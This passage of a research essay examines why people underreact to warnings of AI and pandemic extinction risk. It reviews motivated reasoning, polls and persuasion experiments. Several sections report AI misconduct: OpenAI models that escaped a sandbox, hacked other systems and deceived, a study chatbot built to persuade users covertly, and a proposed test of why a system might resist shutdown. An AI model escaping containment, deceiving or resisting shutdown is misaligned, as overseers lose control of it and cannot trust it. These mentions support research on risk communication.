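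Four motives could have this effect, and each should be strongest in different people:

| Motive | What accepting the danger would cost | Who should reject it most | What should weaken the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Peace of mind | Anxious people who feel powerless | Something they can do about it |
| Group loyalty | Standing among friends and allies | People whose group has taken a side | A warning from inside the group |
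| Dislike of the remedy | A policy or freedom they value | Opponents of the usual remedy | A different remedy |
| Material interest | Income, career or pride in their work | People who develop the technology | Having nothing at stake |

### Comfort and the fear of death

Nearly everyone would find it comforting to believe that there is no danger. Optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports, is one way to stay comfortable. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked American students to compare their chances of various events with their classmates'. On average, they thought themselves less likely to suffer misfortunes such as divorce. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that such answers need not be biased if the misfortune is rare. If 5% of a class will get a disease and everyone knows who, the other 95% can correctly say that their risk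 is below average.

Weinstein's students were comparing themselves with other people, but no one can expect to fare better than others in a catastrophe that kills everyone. This kind of optimism applies better to an engineered pandemic, which a healthy thirty-year-old may assume she would survive.

People can also avoid learning bad news. Huntington's disease is a fatal and incurable brain disorder, and each child of a person with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test shows definitively whether someone has inherited it, but Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2013 that people at risk rarely took the test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it were optimistic about their health and planned for retirement as if they did not have the disease.

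A warning about extinction resembles that test if people think they can't prevent the catastrophe. But people can only avoid a subject they know something about. The very low number of searches for "AI extinction" could come from avoidance, lack of interest or never having heard of it. People also don't avoid bad news in general. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed thousands of headline experiments from the website Upworthy, and each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the rate of clicks by 2.3%.

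#### Terror management theory

Some psychologists give the fear of death a much larger role. In the 1980s Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory, which holds that people control their terror of dying by believing in something that gives life lasting meaning, such as a religion or a nation. If the theory is right, reminding people of death should make them defend that belief more strongly.

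Trippenbach and colleagues use this theory to explain why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public. They argue that stark messages such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attract attention but then trigger these defences, so most people dismiss them. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such messages, and that people who already work on AI safety are unusual.

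One of the theory's classic findings did not replicate in a large study. In 1994 Greenberg and colleagues asked American students to write about their own death or about a neutral subject, and then to judge two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic author more strongly. In the Many Labs 4 project, published in 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. Some laboratories followed the original researchers' advice and others designed their own versions, but neither approach reproduced the effect.

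Pyszczynski and others replied that the project had included laboratories with fewer participants than its plan required, and that the effect appeared in part of the data once they applied the plan strictly. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many rules for whom to include and found mostly evidence against the effect. One failed replication doesn't refute a theory with hundreds of supporting experiments, but that count is weaker evidence than it looks because journals tend to publish positive results.

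Even if the effect is real, it only weakly supports the claim about AI. The experiment measured what students thought of a critic of their country, not whether they believed a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues also report two cases in which the public did engage with death. Stories about suicides linked to chatbots led to a surge of searches, and *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced opinion and policy. They think the film succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If that is right, the main problem with AI warnings is that people have nothing familiar to compare them with, and fear of death is a minor obstacle.

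Campaigners often explain disbelief as denial. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people call AI safety a cult or a conspiracy because those explanations are comforting. This is probably true of some people, but anyone can make the same accusation against those who disagree with them. Widespread denial is also hard to reconcile with a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of Americans said they were concerned about human survival.

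PauseAI also mentions compartmentalisation, which fits the polls better. A man could sincerely tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and then put it out of his mind because thinking about it is unpleasant. Researchers couldn't tell him apart from someone who finds the subject boring unless they offered him something useful to do and he started paying attention.

### Group loyalty and the climate

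Most people gain little from being right about a large public risk. One person's opinion of climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can affect how her friends treat her. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes two hypothetical people: an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his colleagues that he is anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells hers that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Both might be shunned, so each would be better off believing what the group believes, even though everyone suffers if the whole country forms its beliefs this way. Fitting evidence to the position of one's group is called identity-protective cognition.

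Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. If low concern came from poor understanding of science, people who did well on a science quiz and a numeracy test should have been the most concerned. Instead, they were very slightly less concerned (the correlations were −0.05 for the science quiz and −0.09 for the numeracy test).

Values mattered far more. People who favour social hierarchy and little interference with individuals rated the risk 3.15 on average, while those who favour more equality and collective responsibility rated it 7.4. This gap was wider than political orientation alone would predict between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

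Higher test scores went with slightly more concern in the more egalitarian group (0.08) and slightly less in the more hierarchical group (−0.12). The highest scorers were therefore the most divided, as they were on nuclear power. But this widening is small compared with the gap between the groups, since test scores explain only about 1% of the differences in concern within either group.

It is also unclear why knowledge widened the gap. Kahan and colleagues provisionally believe that skilled reasoners are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it. Alternatively, people who follow science closely may have heard more of the arguments popular on their own side.

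### What happened to motivated numeracy

Kahan and colleagues' later experiment used tables about skin cream and gun control and was meant to show how people reason, not just what they conclude. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun control problem. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. The number 223 stands out, but crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better. The original finding, called motivated numeracy, was that skill with numbers helped people only when the answer suited their politics.

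Most attempts to replicate the motivated numeracy effect have failed. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) cite one independent success, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures is Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, which found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that numeracy made it worse. In an email that Gelman (2018) published, Kahan objected that Ballarini and Sloman's study differed too much from his to count as a failed replication, including in sample size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and ideology.

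Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice the size of the original, and one of the original researchers confirmed that their source of participants was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Numerate people did better whether or not the correct answer suited their side. On gun control, people with below-median numeracy were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their side, compared with 2 points for those above the median. This is the opposite of the original pattern, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

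Political loyalty still mattered. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the result favoured their side, or 8.1 points after adjusting for their prior beliefs about the policy. This is decent evidence for a modest motivated bias, but there is little evidence that reasoning ability strengthens it. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) found that people who are more inclined to reflect are, if anything, less prone to motivated reasoning on political topics. We therefore have no good reason to expect this bias to be worst among well-informed sceptics of AI risk.

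### How people can disagree without a motive

Even those 8.1 points may not be entirely due to motive. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) argued in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that much of the research on climate opinion cannot separate the effect of motive from that of honest differences in which sources people trust. The same difficulty arose with Person C, and researchers call it an identification problem.

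Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common types of experiment. In the first, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion, so that it pleases some participants and annoys others. But an unwelcome conclusion is often also surprising, and people who want the truth have good reason to check a surprising result more carefully. In the second, researchers attach the same information to different political parties. But an endorsement by a party someone trusts is also evidence about the information, so a change in her answer does not prove that loyalty caused it.

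Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, show how strongly prior beliefs can affect the way people interpret data when political loyalty is not involved. In October 2020 they gave 1,500 Americans tables about covid-19. One table, on a question unrelated to political identity, compared how often patients with covid-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. Half of the people who saw it got a version with the numbers reversed. Averaged over both versions, 86% concluded from the table that a dry cough was more common with covid-19. They had presumably heard about this symptom and didn't look closely at the numbers. On lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, where the researchers had expected loyalty to matter, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

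The clearest way to test whether a motive affects people's judgment is to assign it at random. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of participants the evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to predict the judge's award. When participants knew which side they represented before they read the evidence, those acting for the plaintiff predicted about $18,600 more than those acting for the defendant. When they learned their side only afterwards, the difference was about $6,900. Because the researchers assigned sides at random, the two groups could not have differed systematically in knowledge or trust. Researchers could do the same for AI by giving participants a small stake in an AI company, some before they read about the risks of AI and others afterwards.

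Researchers can't assign people a political party, but they can make the setting more hostile. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports experiments of this kind on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. Hostility gives people a reason to defend their side without giving them evidence about whether the law works. But it might also make them trust the information less, so the experiments can't fully separate the motive to defend one's side from distrust.

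### Dislike of the remedy

Some people deny a problem because they dislike the usual solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in 2014. In one of their experiments, Republicans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures and a proposed remedy based on either government regulation or the free market. Of those who read about regulation, 22% accepted the forecast, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

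Like the geoengineering experiment, these experiments changed only the remedy. But readers may use the remedy to guess who wrote the warning. A Republican who reads a warning paired with new regulation may conclude that left-wing activists wrote it and trust it less for that reason.

The usual remedies for AI risk also have drawbacks. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. If solution aversion applies here, people who share that fear should tend to deny that AI is dangerous. Results from the September Politico poll, described in Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, suggest that many of them do not deny it. Most respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries.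 Many people, especially Trump voters, prioritized staying ahead.

Some people therefore accept the danger and still reject the remedy, though they may be weighing the danger badly. But these figures cover the whole sample, and solution aversion could still be common among Trump voters. To find out, pollsters could describe a slowdown by the United States alone to some Trump voters and a treaty that also binds China to others, then ask both groups how dangerous AI is. If the second group rated AI as more dangerous than the first did, dislike of a slowdown by the United States alone would be a likely reason.

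### American parties and AI

Group loyalty can affect beliefs about AI only once people see AI as a partisan issue. According to YouGov, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Nearly all of this shift came from liberals becoming more worried.

Group loyalty could have produced this in two ways. Because Trump supports rapid AI development, conservatives may have resisted warnings that would otherwise have alarmed them too. Or liberals may have become more willing to believe the worst about an industry they associate with Trump, in which case the bias increased their concern.

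Liberals and conservatives could also disagree about AI risk without having a motive to accept or reject it. They follow different news sources and may have heard different arguments. A liberal who thinks the Trump administration regulates badly has a reason to expect more harm from AI while that administration is in power. A conservative who generally trusts Trump's judgement may treat his view as evidence. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what people had heard about AI and whom they trusted, as well as how they voted.

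In another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. If Independents have less reason to defend a party's position, this suggests that loyalty lowers Republicans' concern more than it raises Democrats'. But Independents are an imperfect comparison, because many lean towards one of the parties.

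The parties are close on some points. Ortutay and Sanders describe concern about the speed of AI development as bipartisan, and few Americans think that either party handles AI better. Most adults (67%) disapprove of how Trump deals with AI.

Group loyalty is also a poor explanation for AI's low salience. Salience was still very low in Gallup's September survey, after liberals had become much more worried about AI. If loyalty were the main obstacle, liberals, at least, should have made AI a priority by then.

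### Where covid-19 came from

The closest biological equivalent is the dispute over whether covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. In February 2020 a group of scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Trump promoted the laboratory explanation that spring, and in a Pew Research Center survey Republicans were considerably more likely than Democrats to accept it. In May 2021 President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate further. By July, 52% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans favoured the laboratory explanation in a poll by Politico and Harvard.

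Some Democrats may have rejected the idea because it was Trump's and accepted it because Biden took it seriously. But Biden's order also suggested that informed officials found the idea plausible, so a Democrat who only wanted the truth could have changed her mind too. The Republicans who dismissed the *Lancet* statement were not necessarily biased either. Peter Daszak, who organised it, led a group that had worked with the Wuhan laboratory, and the original statement did not disclose this.

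Party loyalty gives Republicans a reason to believe in the danger of a pandemic caused by a laboratory. A laboratory accident would put the blame on China and on American health officials whom many Republicans distrust, and in May 2025 Trump restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Liberals are now more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, while conservatives have been readier to believe that a laboratory caused a pandemic. So neither side rejects catastrophic technology risks in general.

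### Life scientists and AI developers

Most people don't earn a living from virology or AI, so material interest is more likely to affect specialists than the general public. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 life scientists at a leading US university in early 2022, all from laboratories that alter genetic material in organisms, cells or viruses. The researchers asked some about laboratory accidents, some about deliberate misuse and some about published results that could help someone cause harm. One question was how much harm their laboratory could do if people there were not careful, and 71 of the 91 answers were "no harm at all" or "a small amount of harm".

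These scientists had reasons to prefer that answer. Most thought career pressures discourage researchers from spending time on such risks, and only seven thought the pressures encourage it. One respondent worried that science would get lost in "mazes of senseless bureaucracy".

But most of the answers may have been correct. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola. Of the 102 scientists who gave their level, 98 worked at level 2 (including an enhanced version of it) or below, four at level 3 and none at level 4. Only 15 of 96 worked in laboratories with pathogens that spread through the air. An accident in most of these laboratories might make a technician ill but would be very unlikely to start a pandemic.

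Biosafety levels are less informative about misuse and dangerous publications, because they mainly reflect the organisms in the laboratory. The mousepox experiment was worrying because of its technique, and Greene and colleagues note that even a computer model of a virus can have harmful uses. Most of the scientists who gave higher estimates of harm had been asked about misuse or publications. Junior researchers most often answered that they had never, or almost never, considered these possibilities in their own laboratory.

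Missing knowledge could explain this just as well as motive. About 70% of the scientists had received training on accidents, compared with 13% on deliberate misuse and 7% on dangerous information. They would likely think less often about risks they were never taught to look for.

Professors have more to lose than their staff if someone decides that the laboratory's work is too dangerous, so if material interest were the main obstacle, professors should think about the risks least. But 8 of 19 professors considered the risks at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should, compared with 9 of 65 junior researchers. The numbers are small, and professors were more likely to think that considering the risks was part of their job, so the result doesn't rule out motivated bias. A better test would be to have outside experts rate the risk of each laboratory's work and see whether the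 people who work there rate it lower.

At least one AI researcher has admitted that he had a motive for avoiding the subject. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, on why he was slow to take the warnings seriously: "I didn't want to think too much about it". He said it was hard for his ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. People are not always right about why they used to believe something, but he had little to gain from this explanation.

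Material interest doesn't stop everyone from accepting the danger. Bengio eventually changed his mind, and the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* publicly acknowledged a risk in their own work. Material interest may not always push people towards denial either, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

Even if only specialists have a material interest in rejecting the subject, that interest could affect what the public knows. Large majorities of the life scientists in the survey said their laboratory meetings never or almost never covered misuse or dangerous information. If career pressures are part of the reason, few of these scientists will raise the subject with a journalist, and readers who have no wish to avoid it may never hear about it.

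## What happens when people are given information or a vivid story?

People who have never heard of a danger may only need to be told about it. Researchers can test this by choosing at random who gets the information, so that people who already worry about AI can't select themselves into the informed group. If missing knowledge is the obstacle, facts and arguments should raise concern, most of all among people who are new to them. If people already know enough but the danger feels remote, a vivid story should raise concern more than another fact would.

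Few studies are that clean. Several have no control group, and most vivid stories also contain facts.

### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

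Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, analysed responses from the 89 audience members who answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the answers of people who knew least about the subject changed most.

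| How much they had heard of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about it.)

The knowledge-gap explanation predicts this pattern. It also fits with Field's survey, in which AI experts barely changed their views after reading a short text, and with a much longer exchange of arguments between forecasters, who changed their minds little.

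But in the same survey, people who knew the argument well before the event were no more worried at that point than people who had heard only a little of it. If learning the argument makes people worry, the first group should have started out more worried. The likely explanation is that newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are already alarmed. The audience's starting average of 50.5% was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although only the audience was asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

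The event may also have been less powerful than it looks, because newcomers started high. They went from roughly 50% to 62%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The same change in odds would have moved someone from 5% to about 8%.

There was no control group, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments rather than from answering the same question twice or from politeness towards a speaker who was still in the room. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

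Even the pattern in the table is open to doubt, because the survey asked about prior familiarity only at the end. Respondents who had just heard several surprising arguments might well decide that they had known only a little beforehand, and their estimates would probably have risen too. There were also only ten experts. If each had the same 22% chance of raising their estimate as the people who had heard a great deal, there would be about a 1 in 12 chance that none of the ten did.

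The event also raised the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had known little. This may not be an improvement, since an hour is a short time to become sure about the odds of human extinction.

### Articles, short arguments and headlines

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven news items about AI, each to a different group of 50 Americans. Before and after, it asked participants an open question about the most likely causes of human extinction. The share who became more aware of AI by this measure ranged from around 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for an item from *The Economist*. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

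These results are less impressive than they look. Someone who has just watched a video about dangerous AI will naturally think of AI when a researcher asks about extinction a few minutes later. The Observatory used no comparison group and did not contact participants again.

Items from trusted outlets also tended to have more effect. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with roughly 58% for Fox News. Person C, who discounted test results from a group she distrusted, would respond this way. But the items also differed in content. The Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while the *Economist* item was about how to stop AI going rogue. Showing everyone the same article under different logos would have been a better test of whether trust mattered.

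A 2024 poll shows why a control group matters. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI causes extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. Of the 500 people in the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. The 5-point difference between the share who raised their estimate and the share who lowered it is close to what chance could produce in a sample of this size.

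One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that claimed to explain how AI might threaten humanity but said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It was among the least effective at raising their estimates of the risk, so they did respond somewhat to the content, but their ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether a text contains a real argument.

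An earlier round listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. Counterarguments didn't have this effect at Harvard, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

The argument that experts give extinction a substantial chance, for example 5%, did worst. Participants' own estimates beforehand were higher, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. A person who thinks the chance is 11% and learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower her estimate. Information can therefore work as it should and leave people less concerned, but a campaigner who measures success by the rise in concern would count that as a failure.

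#### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested the concern that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with a few lines of text about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

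Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about a quarter of participants moving up one step. A version with a ten-point scale gave a weaker result that could be due to chance. The effect was modest, but a large one would have been worrying because the headlines contained very little evidence.

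Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. People in every group still thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

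The result is good evidence that one kind of concern doesn't reduce the other. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because people rated each danger separately and never had to choose between them. Someone can rate every danger 8 out of 10 and still write to their representative about only one.

### Making a danger feel close

Psychologists call an event psychologically distant if it seems far from the self in time, space, social connection or likelihood. People tend to think about distant events in the abstract and about close ones in concrete detail. An AI catastrophe could seem distant in several of these ways, since it lies in the future, has never happened to anyone and may never happen. Someone with good reason to think a danger very unlikely is right to feel that it is remote, so a sense of distance is not always a mistake.

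Researchers at the University of Michigan built a program to reduce this distance. A participant answers questions about her life, and the program uses her answers to write the opening of a story in which some event happens to her. It also works out how the event would affect her and plans a plot. She then writes the rest. When she pauses, the program suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

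*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the program in two experiments. In the first, with 1,007 people, some participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, with 894 people, some wrote about an ordinary day disrupted by a cyberattack on satellites. The others read a set text on the same subject or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations.

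| | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the set text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the set text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the set text. The program made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy opinions much more for satellites. So making a danger feel closer does not reliably change what people want done about it.

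Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already formed their opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity. The results by familiarity partly support this. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story shifted attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations more than the set text, while among the rest it made almost no difference. For satellite cybersecurity, the effects were again larger among people less familiar with the topic, but the difference was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

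#### What the stories had in them

These experiments tested whether a personal story works better than an ordinary one, not whether vividness works better than facts. The set text on science funding was itself a moving story about a girl cured of cancer by an experimental treatment, and the other set text described everyday life after a satellite attack.

People also learned from the stories. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the substantive comments on what had worked were about everyday uses of satellites that participants had not noticed before, such as card payments. One person realised only while writing the story how much of what they used depended on satellites. This person had lacked knowledge, and a plain list of services that need satellites might have helped nearly as much.

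The measurements also overlap somewhat. One of the two questions about science funding asked how much people thought they had personally benefited from American science, which is similar to asking how close the subject feels. This overlap can't explain the whole effect for satellites, because the story also raised support for spending by 0.51 standard deviations compared with the set text, and willingness to vote or speak out against cuts by 0.41.

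Neither topic was AI or a biological catastrophe. If the researchers are right that stories have less effect on people with settled opinions, a story about an engineered pandemic might work as the satellite story did, because few people seem to have firm views on laboratory rules. A story about AI might have less effect now that the subject is in the news every day and has begun to divide the parties.

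Extinction is also hard to tell as a story. The writer can survive a satellite attack and describe inconveniences such as the queue at the cash machine, but a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one to describe what happens next. Some participants complained that even the satellite scenario was implausible, and one called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. About 13% of the substantive complaints in the science experiment were of this kind. For example, someone who has just imagined nursing her children through a pandemic may buy masks but not think about how a government should supervise laboratories.

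### When a real incident supplies the story

According to Fortune (2026), two OpenAI models escaped in July 2026 from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. The full details came out between two rounds of focus groups on AI risk, so the rounds happen to compare two ways of making a catastrophe seem possible.

Engagious, a consultancy, played spoken messages to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In the first round, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second round replaced the warnings with an account of an incident in which an OpenAI model left its sandbox, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants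 had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that this version had a sizable persuasive effect.

Either missing knowledge or bias could explain this result, because participants learned a fact they hadn't known and learned it through a dramatic story. They also had good reason to give the incident more weight than the warnings, since it is better evidence by the likelihood-ratio rule. An executive might talk about the danger of his product for many reasons, whereas a model that breaks out of a test environment shows that this can happen.

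Focus groups are small, however, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, the new version acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and it published no figures for the size of the effect. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so the incident may have affected their beliefs more than their policy views.

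Events may have had a similar effect on the wider public. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of people naming AI in response to its open question on extinction rose to 34%, from 24% in December 2025. With about 300 people in each survey, the rise is 10 points, give or take 7, so it is probably real. The Observatory guesses that the rise was caused by faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents that drew heavy media coverage.

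That guess is plausible, but the same news coverage carried warnings from researchers and arguments about what the incidents meant. Nobody can tell from the survey whether people responded to the events, the arguments or the repetition. Warnings of extinction do not seem especially effective by themselves, since they were the weakest theme in a 1,063-person message test reported by Trippenbach and colleagues.

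### How long the change lasts

None of these studies of AI risk followed up with participants months later. The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from research on political persuasion, much of which now uses chatbots.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change British participants' views on policy in written conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they were compared with, including champion debaters. This seems to be mainly because they gave more information. In the first study, AI replies averaged 294 words and debaters' replies averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

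Facts seem to change minds, at least in the short term. After a median of ten months, though, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4.

Two other studies measured the decline over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In a side test for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect on their opinions was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

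| Who did the persuading, and about what | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, social media | 3 weeks | 60% | Velez and colleagues |
| AI, British politics | 1 month | 36% to 42% | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* |
| AI, British policy | About 10 months | 15% | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| People, British policy | About 10 months | 5% | Hackenburg and colleagues |

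If the effects had kept shrinking at the first month's rate, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. The 15% that did remain suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly, unless the last 1.9 points are a chance result. If the Harvard audience's 6.4-point rise faded in the same way, it would fall to about 2.5 points after a month and 1 point after ten. This is only a rough estimate, because a live talk on extinction differs in many ways from a chat about policy.

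The reason persuasion fades matters for deciding whether missing knowledge or bias better explains low engagement. A sound argument doesn't become weaker in ten months, so people who understood and accepted it should still be persuaded. If they aren't, they may have forgotten it, in which case they lack the knowledge again. They may have heard good counterarguments since. Or they may have agreed mainly because they had just heard a persuasive speaker, and never changed their minds much. Follow-up surveys could distinguish some of these cases by asking people what they remember.

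Striking formats may lose more of their effect over time than plain ones. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared two ways of correcting common misconceptions, a conversation with an AI tutor and a textbook passage. In the study, the tutor worked better at first. Two months later its advantage had shrunk, though both groups still did better than people who had received neither. A study that measures only the immediate effect could therefore overstate the effect of a vivid story.

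#### One long conversation or many passing remarks

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues examined how a message reaches people. They gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

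The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to shifts of 21 percentage points and 1 point, respectively. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, so the 0.36 figure does not show whether the change lasted.

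Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so. Even among those who did, it shifted views by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is apparently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Much of the public probably hears about catastrophic risks in the same way, through a headline or a sentence in a longer news report. If such mentions work like the chatbot's asides, years of them could leave people vaguely uneasy without understanding the argument. The comparison is imperfect, because a newspaper can put a danger on its front page, while the chatbot was instructed to be discreet. Still, it may explain how people could hear about AI risk repeatedly and remain as open to persuasion as the newcomers at Harvard.

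### An experiment to separate facts from vividness

No study described here varies information and vividness independently and measures what people do months later. Such an experiment would need four randomly assigned groups that all spend the same amount of time on the same danger.

| | Plain text | Personal story |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | A summary of what most people have already heard, for example that some experts fear losing control of AI | A story about the participant's own life during an AI catastrophe, with no explanation of how it came about |
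| New facts and arguments | An explanation of why a system might resist shutdown, with the results of relevant tests | The same explanation and results, worked into the story |

A short quiz before the experiment would measure what each participant knows. Repeating it afterwards would show whether the stories had taught anything by accident, as the satellite story did. The researchers should also ask beforehand about jobs, investments and party loyalty to identify people with a reason to reject the message.

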